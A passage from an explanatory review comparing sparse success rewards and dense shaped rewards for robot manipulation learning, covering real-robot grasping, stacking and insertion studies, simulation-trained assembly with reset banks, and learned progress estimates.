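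The correction method reached 95% to 100% success on all ten tasks, while SERL did poorly. SERL succeeded a few times during training but could not learn to repeat those successes efficiently. The correction improved the simulation policy's success rate by 38.4% in relative terms, so the policy alone must have succeeded in roughly 70% of attempts. A robot that already succeeds this often collects sparse rewards from the first few minutes. Among other differences between the two methods, Guo and colleagues added fast successes to the demonstrations during training. On two tasks where they left this out, success was 95% and 80% instead of 100%.

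SERL's weak results here don't contradict the 100% success rate in its own paper, because that paper used different tasks and demonstrations recorded by people. Guo and colleagues also ran HIL-SERL for half an hour per task, with 20 human demonstrations and frequent corrections. HIL-SERL reached about the same success rate as their method and completed the tasks faster, partly because the human demonstrations were faster than the simulation policy's.

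Guo and colleagues' method needs a reasonable starting policy, because the correction cannot fix a simulation policy that almost never succeeds on the real robot. They trained the simulation policy with a dense reward, so that reward also contributed to the result. On the real robot, they decided against a distance reward because the walls of the socket can block the direct path to the goal.

Prior data helps some algorithms more than others. In *Learning on the Job*, Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2022) recorded about 70,000 attempts with 50 connectors and used them to train a policy and a classifier for the sparse reward. They then tested the policy on four connectors left out of training, starting 10 to 20 mm from the socket. At first it succeeded in 0 to 6 of 20 attempts, depending on the connector. After 200 practice attempts, or about 50 minutes, it succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20. A version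 based on SAC never succeeded, before or after practice.

The same study tested how much a better reward classifier helps. Ordinary training produced a classifier that was 76% accurate on unseen connectors. Nair and colleagues raised this to 88% with a method that separates features common to all connectors from those specific to one. With the better classifier alone, final success rose from 0 to 20 out of 20 on one connector, but hardly changed or fell on the other three. All four connectors reached at least 15 out of 20 only when they trained the policy with the same method too. An accurate reward was therefore not enough for a policy that could not interpret images of a new connector.

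Prior knowledge explains most of the differences so far, but some evidence suggests that a dense reward can still help a robot that has plenty of successful examples. *TaRL* (2026) trains a model to estimate progress from touch sensors. For each task, the team recorded 90 successful and 90 failed attempts on a real robot and trained policies on these recordings alone. Some policies used only a sparse reward, based on a person's success labels, while others also used the progress reward. Those with the progress reward did substantially better at picking up a peg and inserting it. On a separate task, picking up a cube, success rose from 37% to 97%.

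Neither policy collected its own data, so exploration cannot explain this gap. The progress reward must have helped the algorithm identify which recorded actions had led to success. This differs from the 2017 simulations, where a shaped reward added little once the robot had demonstrations. One possible reason is that those robots could keep practising and correct their critics' mistakes, which a policy trained only on recordings cannot do. The quality of the dense reward also matters. On three real insertion tasks with otherwise matched settings, Nie and colleagues found that success after 30 minutes depended on which progress model provided the reward.

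A lab could test the two explanations by training a real robot on one connector with a sparse reward and with a good dense reward, each with and without demonstrations. Five runs of each combination would make 20 runs, or 20 to 50 hours of training at the 1 to 2.5 hours that HIL-SERL needs for most tasks. If all five runs with one reward beat all five with the other, the difference would be unlikely to be luck, because two equally good rewards would produce that particular order only once in 252 experiments.

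## What do grasping and other manipulation experiments show?

Sparse rewards work better for picking objects out of a bin than for inserting a plug. Each attempt lasts only seconds, and a simple program that lowers the gripper at a random spot and closes it will sometimes grasp an object. A camera can confirm the result, and the robot resets the scene by dropping the object back in. Stacking blocks or packing a box takes several steps that all have to go right, so an untrained robot almost never succeeds by chance.

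### Grasping with a reward for lifting

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, used seven real arms to train a policy that picks up unfamiliar objects, guided by one camera over the robot's shoulder. An attempt ended when the policy chose to stop, or after 20 steps. The reward was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{at the end, if the gripper holds an object above a set height} \\ 0 & \text{at the end, if it does not} \\ -0.05 & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

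To check for success, the robot moved its arm out of view, photographed the bin, dropped whatever it was holding and took a second photograph. If the two pictures differed enough, the attempt counted as a success. A policy cannot earn a false success by hiding the bin behind the arm. Of the final policy's 28 attempts that the check counted as failures, 3 were successful grasps.

Random actions earned the reward too rarely to learn from, so the team wrote a script that picked a random spot, lowered the open gripper, closed it and lifted. The script succeeded in 15–30% of attempts. According to the paper's main text, data collection started with this script, but according to an appendix, the real robots started with a grasping model from earlier work. In simulation, both starting points led to the same final performance.

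Over four months, the arms made 580,000 attempts in about 800 robot hours. They ran unattended at night and at weekends. A policy trained only on recordings of these attempts picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts. After 28,000 more attempts with the latest version of the policy, success reached 96%. An earlier method, which predicted only whether the next grasp would succeed, reached 78% after training on 900,000 grasps.

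Because the reward depended on how the attempt ended, the robot could gain by letting go and trying again. It learned to separate objects before grasping, to knock over a bottle that was easier to pick up lying down, and to regrasp objects that slipped. In one test, a person pushed a tennis ball away the first time it was between the robot's fingers. The policy still picked it up in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the earlier method. Nobody had written a reward for regrasping, and a staged reward for having the fingers around an object would have dropped when the robot opened them.

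The small step penalty also helped. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained two policies on the same recordings, using only camera images. On the real robots, the policy trained without the penalty succeeded in 53% of attempts, and the one trained with it succeeded in 63%. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, another way to encourage speed, cut success to 28%. At 0.7, a success ten steps away is worth 0.03, compared with 0.35 at 0.9.

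Like other time penalties, this one can make it pay to give up. With a discount factor of 0.9, a certain grasp after $n$ penalised steps returns

$$0.9^n - 0.05\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9} = 1.5 \times 0.9^n - 0.5$$

This is positive up to $n = 10$. For longer grasps, the robot would do better to stop at once, for a return of 0. The team found that the critic's targets stayed between 0 and 1 in practice, so this does not seem to have been a problem for grasps this short.

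The variety of the data also mattered. In simulation, training on 300,000 transitions from the script produced a policy with 20% success, and training on 300,000 from a half-trained policy produced one with 37%. A mixture of 150,000 from each produced one with 86%, although the script and the half-trained policy both succeeded about 30% of the time. The script always made similar movements, so its data gave the critic few bad actions to compare with the good ones. Kalashnikov and colleagues did not compare these results with training on a dense reward.

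### Stacking and auxiliary tasks

DeepMind studied a harder task, in which an arm has 20 seconds to stack a red object on a blue one while ignoring a green one. The objects come in five sets of shapes. Some roll easily, and one blue object has sloping sides, so the robot may have to tip it over before stacking the red object on it.

In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) used a shaped reward in simulation and a sparse reward for data from real robots. They first trained expert policies in simulation, where the program knows every position and practice is quick. They then trained a camera-based policy to imitate the experts, and it succeeded in 68% of attempts on real robots. Next they recorded 85,213 real attempts with a similar policy, which succeeded 70% of the time, and trained a new policy on the recordings with the sparse reward, which was 1 at each step when the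 stack was in place and 0 otherwise. The new policy succeeded in 82% of attempts.

Success depended on the recordings as well as the reward. When Lee and colleagues used the same algorithm and sparse reward to train a policy on 67,446 recorded attempts by a hand-written program, the policy succeeded in 43% of its attempts, while the program succeeded in 51%.

Two years later, much of the same group trained a policy for this task from scratch on real robots, without a simulator or demonstrations. Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, used Scheduled Auxiliary Control, or SAC-X, which Riedmiller and colleagues had introduced in 2018. Despite its name, it is a different algorithm from soft actor-critic. The robot learns several tasks at once, each with its own reward:

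| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Open | Proportional to how far the gripper is open |
| Reach and grasp | Closeness to the red object, plus a reward for contact |
| Lift | Proportional to the red object's height |
| Place | Based on the red object's distance from a point above the blue one |
| Stack | Only when the red object is on the blue one |
| Stack and leave | Only when the stack is in place and the gripper is at least 10 cm away |

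The last task is the goal, and the other five are auxiliary. During an attempt, a scheduler decides which task's policy to run and when to switch. It learns which sequences of tasks lead to the main reward. The program stores every transition with all six rewards, so an attempt at lifting also provides data for the stacking critic. The critics share most of their network, so learning the easy tasks can help with the hard one.

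Four of these rewards are at least partly dense, but SAC-X never adds them to the main reward. The main policy gets no reward for holding the red object just above the blue one, whereas Popov and colleagues' simulated arm received almost half the maximum per-step reward for hovering like this.

After ten robots had made about 330,000 attempts, the policy succeeded only 26% of the time. Lampe and colleagues then trained larger networks from scratch on the same recordings, and the best succeeded in 92% of attempts. Evaluating the candidates added 70,000 attempts, and further training on all the data raised the success rate to 96%. At up to 20 seconds each, the 400,000 attempts took as much as 2,200 robot hours, not counting resets. The success rate rose from 26% to 92% without new data or changes to the rewards, so a poor result with a sparse reward can have causes other than the reward.

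The team also tested whether the auxiliary rewards still helped after the data had been collected. They trained two policies on the same recordings. The one trained on all six tasks succeeded in 86% of attempts, and the one trained on the main sparse reward alone succeeded in 74%. Nearly all the difference came from the three harder sets of shapes. On one of them, success was 87% with the auxiliary tasks and 51% without. Both policies learned from data that the auxiliary tasks had helped to collect, so the comparison probably understates their value.

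In simulation, the team replaced the separate tasks with a single staged reward that combined the same components. The robot could not learn to stack consistently, either when they collected the data with this reward or when they used it to train on data collected with four of the separate tasks (reaching and grasping, lifting, placing and stacking). The data was limited to about 40,000 attempts. Lee and colleagues' simulated experts did learn from a shaped reward, but they had as much practice as they needed.

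The improvement from 82% to 96% between the two studies was not due to SAC-X alone. Lampe and colleagues also gave the policy measurements of force, which earlier work had left out because they were hard to simulate. Adding these measurements raised success from 43% to 78% on the set with the sloping blue object.

### A dense reward for a robot hand

A dense reward is easier to build when a sensor can measure progress directly. Haarnoja and colleagues, for example, trained a three-fingered hand to turn a valve to a set position, and a small motor attached to the valve measured its angle for the reward. The motor also reset the valve after each attempt. The policy learned the task in 20 hours from camera images alone, and in 3 hours when it received the valve's angle directly.

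The remaining angle directly measures progress on the task, and no obstacle blocks the path to the goal as the wall of a socket does. But a finger still has to let go and move back before it can push again, and the angle does not improve while it does so, so the robot needs a critic that estimates future reward. The experiment did not include a reward given only for completing the turn, so it cannot show how much time the dense reward saved.

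### Fine-tuning policies that already succeed sometimes

Since 2025, many labs, like Xu and colleagues, have started training from a large pretrained policy instead of an untrained network. Such a policy may complete a new task only one time in five, but that is often enough for it to learn from a sparse reward.

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DSRL for diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts with a list of random numbers, $w$, and refines it step by step into a movement. In the version used here, the refinement itself involves no further randomness, so the state $s$ and the noise $w$ determine the action:

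$$a = \pi_{\text{pre}}(s, w)$$

Normally the program draws the large network's noise input, $w$, at random. DSRL trains a small actor and critic to choose $w$ and leaves the large network unchanged. The large network turns most noise into a sensible movement, so the robot explores by choosing between such movements. This is much more likely to lead to a success than adding random jitter to each joint.

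The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A policy trained on ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 episodes of DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. With the same demonstrations and amount of practice, RLPD, the algorithm that HIL-SERL is built on, succeeded in 0 of 10, even with human corrections. Forty episodes is a short run for RLPD, but the comparison shows how much faster a robot can learn when it starts from a policy already trained on the demonstrations.

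Wagenmaker and colleagues also applied DSRL to π0, a general-purpose policy with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 episodes, the robot turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 5. It put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 15, a difference that could be chance. DSRL can only choose among movements that the pretrained policy can produce, so it may not help if none of them works. The real-robot tests did not include a dense reward, though Nie and colleagues later used DSRL to test Event2Reward.

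### When time and failure also count

Longer tasks need a way to tell which part of an attempt went wrong. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe Recap, a method that the company Physical Intelligence used to improve a pretrained policy at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the program converts the label into a reward for every step:

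$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Rewards are not discounted, so the return for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps it took. This makes sense for such long tasks, because the robot takes 50 control steps a second and has 200 to 600 seconds, or 10,000 to 30,000 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, a success that far away would be worth almost nothing.

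Like a crash penalty, $C_{\text{fail}}$ has to outweigh the step penalties that a quick failure avoids. If an attempt takes 10,000 steps and succeeds with probability $p$, trying is better than failing immediately only when $p\,C_{\text{fail}}$ is more than 10,000. For a policy that succeeds half the time, $C_{\text{fail}}$ would have to exceed 20,000.

Recap then trains a second network to predict the return from camera images. When an attempt is going well, the return amounts to the number of steps left. Suppose the network predicts 3,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 2,900. The robot has gained 50 steps on the first prediction, so its actions were good. If the second prediction had been 3,100, the robot would have lost 150 steps. The program marks actions as positive if this gain exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, but always marks human corrections as positive.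 The policy trains on all the actions, with the mark as an extra input. The program sets the mark to positive when the policy runs.

The robot therefore gets feedback on individual actions even though a person labels each attempt only once. The network acts as a critic, and its estimate is never part of the reward.

For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections increased the number of items folded per hour by 50%. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections, and the number of boxes assembled per hour doubled. On espresso and a wider range of laundry, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half. In a stricter test that required the shirt's collar to face up, the policy succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections.

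Amin and colleagues trained policies with two other learning algorithms on the same T-shirt data and reward, and both policies folded far fewer items per hour. They did not test a dense reward, which would be as hard to write for a crumpled shirt as for HIL-SERL's timing belt. The method's need for little labeling effort also depends on the policy's earlier training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

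### Learning from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses an even simpler reward. An attempt $\tau$ scores $y(\tau) = 1$ if an operator labels it a success and 0 if not, with no discounting and no penalty for time or failure. The aim is to maximise the success rate $J = \mathbb{E}[y(\tau)]$. The method uses no critic and trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts.

Imitating successes can improve the success rate because, for attempts made by the current policy,

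$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[y(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau)\bigr] = J \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(\tau) \mid \text{success}\bigr]$$

where $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ is the change to the network that would make attempt $\tau$ more likely. The direction that makes successful attempts more likely is also the direction that raises the success rate. The formula also shows why the starting policy matters, since a policy that never succeeds has nothing to imitate.

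The method uses failed attempts to choose which parts of successful attempts to train on more often. It takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end of a failed attempt and finds the ten most similar stretches in the successful attempts. It then adds a second of movement on either side of each stretch. If robots keep dropping the charger, for example, the policy is trained on more examples of robots placing it correctly.

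The hardest task was to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and close it. Training with 96 robots raised success from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 attempts on two robots that had not collected training data. The run lasted just under seven hours, excluding the lunch break. Each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so operators must have labelled and reset roughly 10,000 attempts. Across five tasks, average success rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

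Success labels did not guarantee an improvement. With 16 robots, the box-packing policy reached 86.7%, but when the researchers turned off the search and sampled all successes equally, it reached only 64.2%, well below where it started. The formula assumes small updates on successes from the current policy, whereas the real system made many updates on a mixture of old and new successes. With eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse at box packing and at assembling a stool, possibly because the robots had collected too few kinds of success.

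*Learning from Fleet Experience* also compares its method, on one robot, with a single round of Recap and with RLT, the method from Xu and colleagues' *RL Token*. Its method had the highest success rate on all five tasks, beating each of the other two by about 12 percentage points on average. All three methods relied on success labels, and they used different amounts of data and human help, so the comparison does not show which kind of reward works better. The paper does not test a dense reward for comparison either.

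### What decides whether a success reward is enough

| Task | Starting success | Attempts collected | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping (Kalashnikov and colleagues) | 15–30% | 608,000 | 96% |
| Stacking from scratch (Lampe and colleagues) | Untrained | 400,000 | 96% |
| Stacking after simulation (Lee and colleagues) | 70% | 85,213 | 82% |
| Cube in a bowl (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | 20% | About 40 | 90% |
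| Toaster (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | 25% | 80 | 90% |
| Packing a phone box (*Learning from Fleet Experience*) | 79% | About 10,000 | 98% |

The numbers of attempts are not directly comparable because the grasping policy had to handle objects it had never seen, while the cube policy learned one task in one place. A score of 9 out of 10 is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 56%.

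Whether success labels are enough seems to depend mostly on the robot's starting success rate. When that rate was near zero, as in stacking from scratch, the robot needed auxiliary rewards to find its first successes. Robots that started at 20% or more improved greatly with success labels alone, sometimes within an hour or two of practice.

The number of stages matters mainly because each added stage lowers the success rate. Packing the phone box takes six steps, including closing the lid. If the steps were independent and equally reliable, a policy with 79% overall success would complete each one about 96% of the time. At 79% success, six steps are no obstacle to using a sparse reward, because most attempts earn it. More stages also make it harder to find the cause of a failure, which is why Recap predicts the time remaining and the fleet method searches for similar moments.

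A robot needs a higher starting success rate when each attempt takes more time and human labor. At 1% success, a grasping arm that tries every five seconds would succeed about every eight minutes, with nobody present. A robot packing phone boxes with the same success rate would succeed once in nearly seven hours, and an operator would have to reset the box about 100 times. In that situation, it makes sense to collect more demonstrations first, as the fleet researchers did. Demonstrations and human corrections had brought their policies to an average success rate of 81% before the robots began to learn from their own attempts.

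None of these real-robot studies compared sparse and dense rewards with everything else held equal. They show that robots can learn from success labels alone, but the robots might have needed fewer attempts with a good dense reward. The closest comparison is Lampe and colleagues' test on recorded stacking data, where adding intermediate rewards as separate tasks raised success by 12 percentage points.

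## Does the choice change when the policy is trained in simulation?

Training in simulation removes most of the practical difficulties that distinguish the two rewards on a real robot. One graphics processor (GPU) can simulate thousands of robots at once, so attempts are quick to collect. The simulator also provides exact positions directly, and it can start an episode from any state, such as one with the plug already halfway into the socket.

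A robot needs a reward only while it is learning, so if a lab trains a policy in simulation and runs it unchanged on hardware (zero-shot transfer), nobody has to measure the reward on the real robot. Simulation makes attempts easy to run, which helps the sparse reward, and provides exact positions, which help the dense one, so it isn't obvious in advance which gains more.

### One sparse reward for twenty assembly tasks

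Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, trained a simulated Franka arm on all 20 tasks of an assembly board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The arm has to pick up nuts, gears, pegs, rods and connectors, some only 4 mm across, and fit each one into or onto its counterpart. The reward was the same for every task:

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[d < 1\text{ mm}] - c\,\bigl(\lVert a_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \dot q_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \tau_t\rVert^2\bigr)$$

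Here $d$ is the distance between the part and its fully assembled position, and $a_t$, $\dot q_t$ and $\tau_t$ are the action, the joint speeds and the joint torques. The first term is 1 on success, which ends the episode. The second term penalizes violent movements but does not measure progress, so the reward is still sparse. The dense version adds a reward for bringing the gripper close to the part and another for turning the part to its target orientation, each with a weight of 0.01.

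With about 64,000 simulated robots in parallel, training success was:

| Policy | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 tasks | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| 20 separate policies, average | 81.4% | 78.3% |

Each policy had the same total amount of practice, so the shared policy averaged a twentieth as much practice on each task as a separate policy. The shared policy took 410 GPU-hours to train, and the 20 separate sparse-reward policies took 16,100.

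With the sparse reward, the separate policies almost never managed to fit an M4 nut, a 4 mm peg or a 4 mm rod (0.3% success at most), mainly because such small parts are hard to pick up from the table. If those three tasks count as zero, the other 17 averaged about 96%. With the dense reward, the lowest success rate for a separate policy was 45%, for the M4 nut, so the other 17 tasks can have averaged at most 84%. For policies that learn a single task, the dense reward helped with the parts that were hardest to pick up but lowered the average on the rest. The shared policy learned to fit the small parts without the dense reward, probably because it could practise grasping on larger ones.

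Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to assemble several parts in one episode, in any order, giving the success reward only when every part was in place. In simulation, the success rate fell from 99% with one part to 84% with ten. A robot that fitted each part correctly 98.3% of the time would also assemble all ten in 84% of episodes.

### Where the first successes come from

An untrained robot would normally have nothing to learn from with a reward this sparse. Zhang and colleagues therefore started episodes from a *reset bank*, which they filled before training with saved states for every task. In these states, the part may be loose on the board, held by the gripper, or already partly assembled. The approach comes from OmniReset, which *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced.

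In the earlier three-part example, an untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, but it would succeed once in ten if it started with the plug already lined up. Once it can reliably finish from there, it can start a stage earlier and still succeed often, so it learns the stages in reverse order.

The program also has to decide how often to use each saved state. *Success-guided sampling*, from *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), favours those that the robot solves about half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the program tracks the recent success rate $p_i$ from each state and picks that state with probability

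$$q_i \propto \varepsilon + \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

A state that the robot solves half the time has a weight of 0.5, and one that it solves 99% of the time has a weight of 0.1, ignoring the small constant $\varepsilon$. A state that it never solves has a weight of only $\varepsilon$, so the robot still practices from it occasionally. If every attempt from a state ends the same way, a sparse reward doesn't distinguish better actions from worse ones, so practice from that state is mostly wasted.

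Zhang and colleagues then varied the number of simulated robots and tested each policy on the same set of starting states:

| Parallel robots | Simulated practice | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 38.6% | About 12% |
| 4,000 | 4 years | 78.9% | About 12% |
| 256,000 | 266 years | 97.4% | 77.4% |

The practice times follow from the training settings, under which each simulated robot practised for about nine hours. The choice of starting states mattered a great deal for both rewards. With 256,000 robots but without success-guided sampling, success fell to 84.3% with the sparse reward and 34.3% with the dense one.

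Starting training episodes near the goal partly replaces reward shaping. *A Balanced Data Diet* provides the clearest evidence, from a simulated arm learning to pick up a rod and insert it into a hole. The arm was rewarded only for success, apart from small penalties for failure and abrupt movement. When trained with all three kinds of starting state, it succeeded in 96% of attempts that began with the rod away from the hole. Without the near-goal starts, its success rate was 0% in all three training runs. Someone still has to specify roughly how the task ends, by choosing positions for the rod along its path into the hole. Because this information is in the starting states and not the reward, the robot cannot exploit it by hovering near the hole to collect reward.

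### Was the dense reward a fair opponent?

Zhang and colleagues found that the sparse reward did better than the dense reward they used at every scale they tested, but there are good reasons not to generalize this result to other dense rewards.

The most quoted figure, 17.8%, was measured at only one scale, and results improved with more robots. The shared policy with the dense reward reached 77.4% with four times as many. The error bars at each scale come from repeated evaluations of a trained policy, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

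The team also tried only one dense formula, with weights borrowed from OmniReset, and weights that suit one set-up can fail in another. A rough calculation suggests that this formula may have rewarded holding the part more than finishing the task. An attempt lasts up to 15 seconds, or 375 steps. If each of the two added terms can reach 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a robot that only holds the part in the right orientation collects almost 2 over the full attempt, while finishing earns 1 and stops the reward. Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the added terms favour different partial solutions for different parts. Neither explanation can be complete, because separate policies reached 78.3% with the same formula.

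A better formula can change the result completely. Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, trained a simulated arm to insert a hexagonal peg with a clearance of 0.1 mm. They compared two dense rewards over three training runs each. The first measured the distance between matching points on the peg and the hole, with an extra term for rotation. It encouraged the arm to push down before the peg was lined up, and success stayed near zero. The second was a *gated* reward, which pays for depth only when the peg is aligned:

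$$r = w_{xy}\,r_{xy} + w_R\,r_R + w_z\,e^{-\kappa d_{xy}}\,\mathbf{1}[d_R < \epsilon_R]\,r_z + \dots$$

The terms $r_{xy}$, $r_R$ and $r_z$ reward small errors in sideways position, rotation and depth, and the dots stand for penalties on movement and bonuses for reaching set depths. The depth term is zero if the rotation error $d_R$ is too large, and it shrinks as the sideways error $d_{xy}$ grows. With an illustrative $\kappa$ of 500 per metre, a plug that is 5 mm off centre receives only 8% of the depth reward, and one that is 0.1 mm off receives 95%. Moving a plug down beside the socket would therefore add almost nothing to the reward.

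In simulation, the arm succeeded 98.2% of the time with the gated reward. With the ungated reward, its success rate was nearly 100 percentage points lower, but it rose to 96.5% when Ma and colleagues first trained the arm on a shallower target and then moved the target to the bottom of the hole. Both rewards were dense, and Ma and colleagues did not test a sparse one.

One policy can also learn many tasks from a dense reward. In *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models*, Hansen, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained one system in simulation on 90 insertion tasks, with a reward for closeness, similarity to demonstrated paths, and success. The system learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It succeeded in 56% of attempts to insert parts that were not in its training, compared with 7% for an earlier method without a predictive model. The parts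 started in the gripper, so the robot never faced the grasping problem that stopped some of Zhang and colleagues' policies.

### Comparisons with less practice

Even the smallest run in Zhang and colleagues' *AlphaNIST* used a year of simulated practice with the sparse reward, or about 455 hours per task on average. In *Support2Sim*, Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards with far less practice, changing only the reward between versions. They trained a simulated arm on four tasks, such as putting a banana on a box. Each task got three million steps, which would take one real robot about 83 hours.

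Neither reward led to a complete success in 128 test attempts on any task. With the dense reward, the arm learned to reach all four objects and lifted the banana in 119 of 128 attempts. With the sparse reward, it did not learn to reach any object, although 40% of its training episodes began with the hand above the object, holding it, or holding it over the goal.

This was a hard test for the sparse reward, which came only at the last step of a fixed-length episode of 171 to 281 steps. The discount factor of 0.99 reduced the value of a success to between 0.06 and 0.18 at the start of an episode, even if the robot placed the object early. A policy that copied 3,000 scripted demonstrations, half with deliberately disturbed movements, averaged 91% on the same simulated tasks.

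On an easier task, the choice of reward affected only the speed of learning. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to turn a crystal in an X-ray beam until one of its symmetry axes lined up with the beam. The policy saw only the pattern of spots that the crystal produced. The dense reward for step $t$ was

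$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}}$$

where $d_t$ is the remaining angle, with another 100 for getting within 5° of the target in at most 50 steps. Because of the $\sqrt{t}$, turning towards the target and back again leaves a small profit. But a robot that did this forever would collect only about 60% of what its first step earned, so success remains far more attractive. The sparse version gave −1 per step and 100 for success. In simulation, it learned more slowly but performed equally well by the end. Nothing blocks the crystal's path and each step can turn it by up to 10° about each of two axes, so an untrained policy probably finds the target fairly often.

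In *Play2Perfect* (Lum, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), neither reward was enough without earlier training for a simulated five-fingered hand to learn assembly tasks such as inserting a T-shaped peg and screwing in a furniture leg. Policies trained from scratch had no successes after 24 hours of computing, with either a sparse reward or a dense one for grasping, lifting and following a path.

The team then trained a policy to "play" by moving 1,000 simple objects to random positions and orientations, with a shaped reward for lifting the object and reaching each goal. They fine-tuned the policy on assembly with sparse rewards for a few key positions, such as the peg lined up at the hole. It learned to solve the tasks in about two to five hours of fine-tuning.

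In a simplified version of the task, where the peg started propped up, training from scratch with the dense reward did work, but it took more than 100 hours, compared with 4 hours to fine-tune the policy that had played first. It also produced a fragile technique in which the hand balanced the peg on its thumb. A simulated push of 10 newtons cut that policy's success rate to about 20%, while the fine-tuned policy stayed above 75% even under the strongest pushes.

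### What reached a real robot

| Work | Rewards compared in simulation | Hardware results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sparse and dense | None |
| Chopra and colleagues | Sparse and dense | None |
| Oppliger and colleagues | Sparse and dense | Dense: 100 crystal alignments, taking one or two steps more than in simulation |
| Lum and colleagues | Sparse after play; sparse and dense from scratch | Sparse after play: 60% on insertions with 0.5 mm clearance |
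| *A Balanced Data Diet* | Sparse only | Sparse: 47 of 50 gears, 30 of 49 rods, 18 of 48 nuts |
| Ma and colleagues | Two dense rewards | Gated dense: 75 of 80 insertions with 0.02 mm clearance |

All the hardware results come from zero-shot transfer, and none of these projects tested both a sparse-trained and a dense-trained policy on the real robot. The gated reward has the best insertion record. Ma and colleagues also completed all 20 insertions on a standard test board, and a policy trained only on the simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts with plugs, gears and other parts it had never seen. However, their robot started with the part in its gripper, had the hole's rough position from manual calibration, and measured forces at its fingertips. Without the force readings, policies completed only 45 of the 80 tight insertions. The robots in *A Balanced Data Diet* had to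 find and pick up the parts using cameras, so comparing the success rates reveals little about which reward transfers better.

In *A Balanced Data Diet*, the success rate fell most between simulation and hardware for the nut, from 89% to 37.5%. Much of the difficulty came from the simulated physics. OmniReset had given the gripper pads a friction coefficient of 100, so a part stayed fixed between the fingers however badly the robot held it. The researchers lowered the coefficient to 2, but training became unstable at 1.5 or below. A success check that uses exact positions cannot detect this problem, because the part does reach its goal in the simulator.

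The researchers also had to correct the sparse reward. At first it required one particular side of the nut to face up, although either side works. The robot kept dropping the nut onto the bolt and flipping it, and the researchers suspect the strict condition caused this. The policy completed the task after they relaxed the condition and adjusted the scale of the policy's movements.

### What carries over to learning on hardware

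A lab that trains directly on a robot cannot match the amount of practice available in simulation. In *AlphaNIST*, training with the sparse reward reached 38.6% after a year of simulated practice across 20 tasks, whereas HIL-SERL usually trains for 1 to 2.5 hours on one task and relies on demonstrations and corrections. The advantage of sparse rewards at very large scale is therefore weak evidence for using a sparse reward alone on a real arm. The *Support2Sim* result comes from an amount of practice closer to what a real robot can get, and there the dense reward at least taught the first steps.

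Starting near the goal can also work on a real robot, within limits. The arm can begin with the plug at the opening, or with the plug inserted and then pull it partway out. Using only a record of recent successes, the lab could choose the starting distance at which the robot succeeds about half the time and increase it as the robot improves. But the lab cannot instantly set up thousands of different states on real hardware, such as a nut tilted on its thread.

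A real robot would need precise measurements of the part and the hole to learn from a gated reward like that of Ma and colleagues. It is often easier to use such a reward in simulation and then improve the policy on the real robot with a sparse reward, as Guo and colleagues did when they trained corrections for SPARR.

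## Can a learned progress estimate replace hand-written shaping?

A hand-written dense reward needs measured positions and a formula that suits one task. A vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, needs only camera images and an instruction such as "insert the plug". Researchers train it on videos to score each moment of an attempt between 0 (not started) and 1 (done). The training program can then use the score $p_t$ as a potential and add its discounted change to the sparse reward:

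$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \beta\,(\gamma\,p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

The constant $\beta$ scales the shaping term. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.999$, a step that raises the score from 0.40 to 0.45 adds about 0.05 to the reward, and a step that lowers it back to 0.40 subtracts about the same amount.

### Labels from elapsed time

The model needs training labels, and nobody can score millions of video frames by hand. The usual shortcut is to label each frame of a successful recording with the fraction of the recording that has elapsed, so a frame 5 seconds into a 20-second recording gets 0.25. These labels can be computed automatically, and they come fairly close to the true value of the state, which is what a potential should measure. Halfway through a smooth 100-step success, with a discount factor of 0.99, the label is 0.5 and the true value is 0.61.

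However, the label depends on when the operator stops recording. Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each of their data sources to find when the task was finished. For one source they set that point at 70% of the recording, so the uncorrected label for a finished task would have been 0.7.

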